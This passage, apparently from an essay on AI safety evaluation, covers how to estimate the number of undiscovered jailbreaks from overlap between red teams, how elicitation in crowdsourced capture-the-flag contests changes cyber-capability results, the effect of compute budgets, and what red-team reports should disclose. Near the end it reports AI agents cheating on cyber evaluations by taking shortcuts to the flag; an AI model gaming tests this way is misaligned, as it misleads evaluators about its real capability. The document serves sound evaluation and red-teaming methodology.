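Suppose one red team finds 20 jailbreaks, another finds 15, and 5 of these were found by both. The corrected formula gives 21 × 16 ÷ 6 − 1 = 55 jailbreaks in total. The teams have found 30 between them, so about 25 remain. Unlike the other measures, this one doesn't require the company to know how many hours either team worked.

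The method assumes that every jailbreak is equally easy to find, which is unlikely. Suppose a system has 10 easy jailbreaks that every team finds and 100 hard ones, of which each team finds 10. Each team reports 20. If two teams share the 10 easy jailbreaks and one hard one, the corrected formula gives about 36 jailbreaks instead of 110. Geer relays advice to group flaws by difficulty and estimate each group separately, but this works only if more than one reviewer finds some of the flaws in each group.

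Disclosure and payment rules can also distort the overlap between teams' findings. If teams copy each other's attacks, the overlap grows and the estimate falls, while the reverse happens if they see each other's results and deliberately look elsewhere. A bounty program that doesn't pay for duplicates may never receive the second report of a flaw, which would make the system appear to have many undiscovered flaws. A company that wants to use the method should hide each team's findings from the others and pay for duplicates.

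The company must also decide when two jailbreaks are the same. A jailbreak that differs from another by one sentence could count as a duplicate or as a new finding, and the choice could greatly change the estimate. Records of software vulnerabilities are clearer. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) assembled more than 2,600 vulnerabilities to study how often separate parties find the same one.

A related method, removal-capture, uses two searches of equal effort and removes what the first one finds:

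original number = (first catch)² ÷ (first catch − second catch)

In *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, Aggarwal and Singh of HackerOne apply this to a hypothetical program. One team finds 80 flaws and the next finds 60, which implies 320 in total. An AI system then finds 800 in one pass and 720 in another, which implies 8,000. They argue that better tools reveal flaws that were always there. Their example also shows that these formulas estimate only the number of flaws that a given kind of search can find.

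The result depends heavily on both teams putting in equal effort. Suppose a program has a practically unlimited supply of flaws, but the second team works 25% fewer hours than the first. It finds 60 flaws instead of 80, and the formula again gives 320. A company could conclude that its product is nearly secure when the second team was just tired or badly paid.

Geer wanted such methods to help answer security expert Bruce Schneier's question of whether software flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a program safer if it has only six, but has no detectable effect if it has 6,000. If jailbreaks are dense, a company that follows Schechter's plan might keep buying and fixing them without the reports ever stopping.

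When both searches find nothing, neither formula helps, but a team can still be tested with planted flaws. If it finds eight of ten planted jailbreaks and no real ones, it probably would have found most real jailbreaks of similar difficulty. Aggarwal and Singh report that the best AI systems in a US government contest identified 37% of planted software flaws in 2024 and 86% a year later. If the planted flaws resembled real ones, a null result from the later systems would have been much more informative.

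### Competing to show what a model can do

Capability tests have a similar problem, because poor elicitation can hide what a model can do. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, describe several earlier underestimates. Meta had reported success rates of 5% on one type of hacking task and 24% on another. Google's Project Zero raised the first to 100% and the second to 76% by changing the software around the model. On another benchmark, five weeks of work increased the success rate from 40% to 92%.

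Petrov and Volkov, of Palisade Research, tested whether outside teams could reduce such errors by competing for prizes. In March 2025, they opened two Hack The Box capture-the-flag contests to AI agents. They offered $7,500 for the first contest and invited the same teams to the second.

| | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| Registered teams | 403 | 8,129 |
| Challenges | 20 | 62 |
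| AI agents | 7 | 4 |
| Solved by the best agent | 19 | 20 |
| Rank of the best agent | 20th | 859th |
| Solved by Palisade's own agents | 19 and 14 | 5, 3 and 2 |

Palisade had chosen the first set of challenges so that one of its existing agents would solve about half. That agent solved 14 of the 20, and four of the seven agents each solved 19. The best agent ranked in the top 5% of all registered teams, or the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

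The crowd added little to the first estimate, because another of Palisade's own agents, an off-the-shelf coding tool with instructions for this kind of contest, also solved 19 challenges. The winning team spent about 500 hours developing its agent, and another team that solved 19 spent 17 hours. The challenges were too easy to show whether the extra work made a difference.

The second contest provides better evidence for crowdsourcing. An outside agent solved 32% of the challenges, while Palisade's best solved 8%. Petrov and Volkov explain that their software wasn't designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required. If they had tested only their own agents, they would have seriously underestimated what AI could do.

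Who took part again depended on the incentives. Palisade invited nine security startups, three groups of researchers and two leading AI companies. Only two of the 14 accepted, and neither was a startup. Another startup and three individuals asked to join without an invitation. Even if the team that worked 500 hours had won the whole prize pool, it would have earned $15 an hour. The competition was cheap for Palisade partly because participants had reasons besides the prize money to do the work.

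The winning agent later entered more contests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports its results in five events that year. In one, it captured 41 of 45 flags and won $50,000. The agent's makers concluded that well-designed agents had solved this type of contest. They were reporting on their own product, but the prize and rankings support their claim that it was highly capable. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a 24-hour university contest in which people worked with AI assistants while autonomous agents attempted the same challenges. This design can distinguish what agents can do alone from what they can do with human help.

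Harder tests have since become too easy. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. Once a model completes a test, the result is only a lower limit on its ability, however much effort the testers made.

Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A contest that checks only whether an agent submitted the correct flag may count a shortcut as a solution. Prizes give teams little reason to report such shortcuts, so organisers need to inspect how the agents reached their answers.

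### When effort is bought as compute

Publication rights and career prospects don't affect how long an AI agent searches. The tester sets a budget, and logs can record exactly how much of it the agent used. This removes much of the uncertainty about search time, but the size of the budget can greatly change the result.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares budgets of 2.5 million and 50 million tokens per task. With the smaller budget, the most advanced models had an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With the larger budget, they had the same chance on tasks that take about 14 hours. No model completed one of AISI's simulated networks with a budget below 30 million tokens. A small budget tends to cut off the longest tasks first, and these may be the most important for judging danger.

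Larger budgets don't always raise scores. On a healthcare benchmark, every model reached a plateau within its usual budget. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, concludes that a raw score is sufficient when a larger budget barely changes it, but that a steeply rising score needs a measure that accounts for spending. Testers should therefore publish scores at several budgets. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, it is a lower limit on the model's capability.

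When machines do the searching, the amount of useful search in a million tokens can vary greatly with the skill of the people who set up the agent. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions of one cyber agent, which raised its success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved agent also needed only about 13% as many tokens to reach a 25% success rate.

The incentive to stop early moves from the red teamer to whoever pays for the compute. A developer that checks results as they arrive could stop the search while the results still look reassuring. Setting the budget before the test would prevent this, although the developer could still set it too low. An independent evaluator could rerun the search with ten times the budget to see whether the conclusion changes.

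Dollar costs also go out of date. If compute prices halve, an attacker can run a $14,200 search for $7,100 even though the safeguards are the same. Reports should include the number of tokens and the date as well as the cost.

### What a report needs to state

"No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the result. A useful report would include at least the following.

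| Subject | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | Number of people, skills, selection, previous experience with the system, and any stake in its release | Experts may find in hours what a crowd misses |
| For how long | Total hours, hours per person, and when and why people stopped | Many short searches can miss what one long search would find |
| For what reward | Hourly pay, prizes, payment for duplicates, and what counted as success | People stop when more work no longer pays |
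| Under which disclosure rule | Publication rights, embargo, credit, identity checks and legal protection | The rules affect who takes part and what an unclaimed reward means |
| What they saw of others' work | Earlier attacks, rankings, announced successes and contact between participants | Shared methods change both the speed of the search and the overlap |

For an AI agent, the report should also give the model, its tools, the token budget and any human guidance. For every search, it should identify the safeguard version and describe any methods the rules excluded. It should include the results of every team that searched, successful or not.

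A complete statement might read: "Twenty invited specialists worked a total of 1,700 hours, and five of them worked more than 150 hours each. They earned $100 an hour plus $30,000 for the first universal jailbreak. They could publish a general description after 90 days and saw none of each other's results." A reader could then judge whether the search resembled what a serious attacker might do. A search with the same total hours from 340 unpaid volunteers working five hours each would deserve much less confidence.

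None of this requires a company to publish a working attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* withholds its attack prompts and code but keeps the underlying evidence for controlled review. Timm and colleagues offer an unredacted version of their report to governments, AI developers and established security researchers on request. A company could similarly restrict access to its red teamers' findings and still publish their hours, pay and terms.
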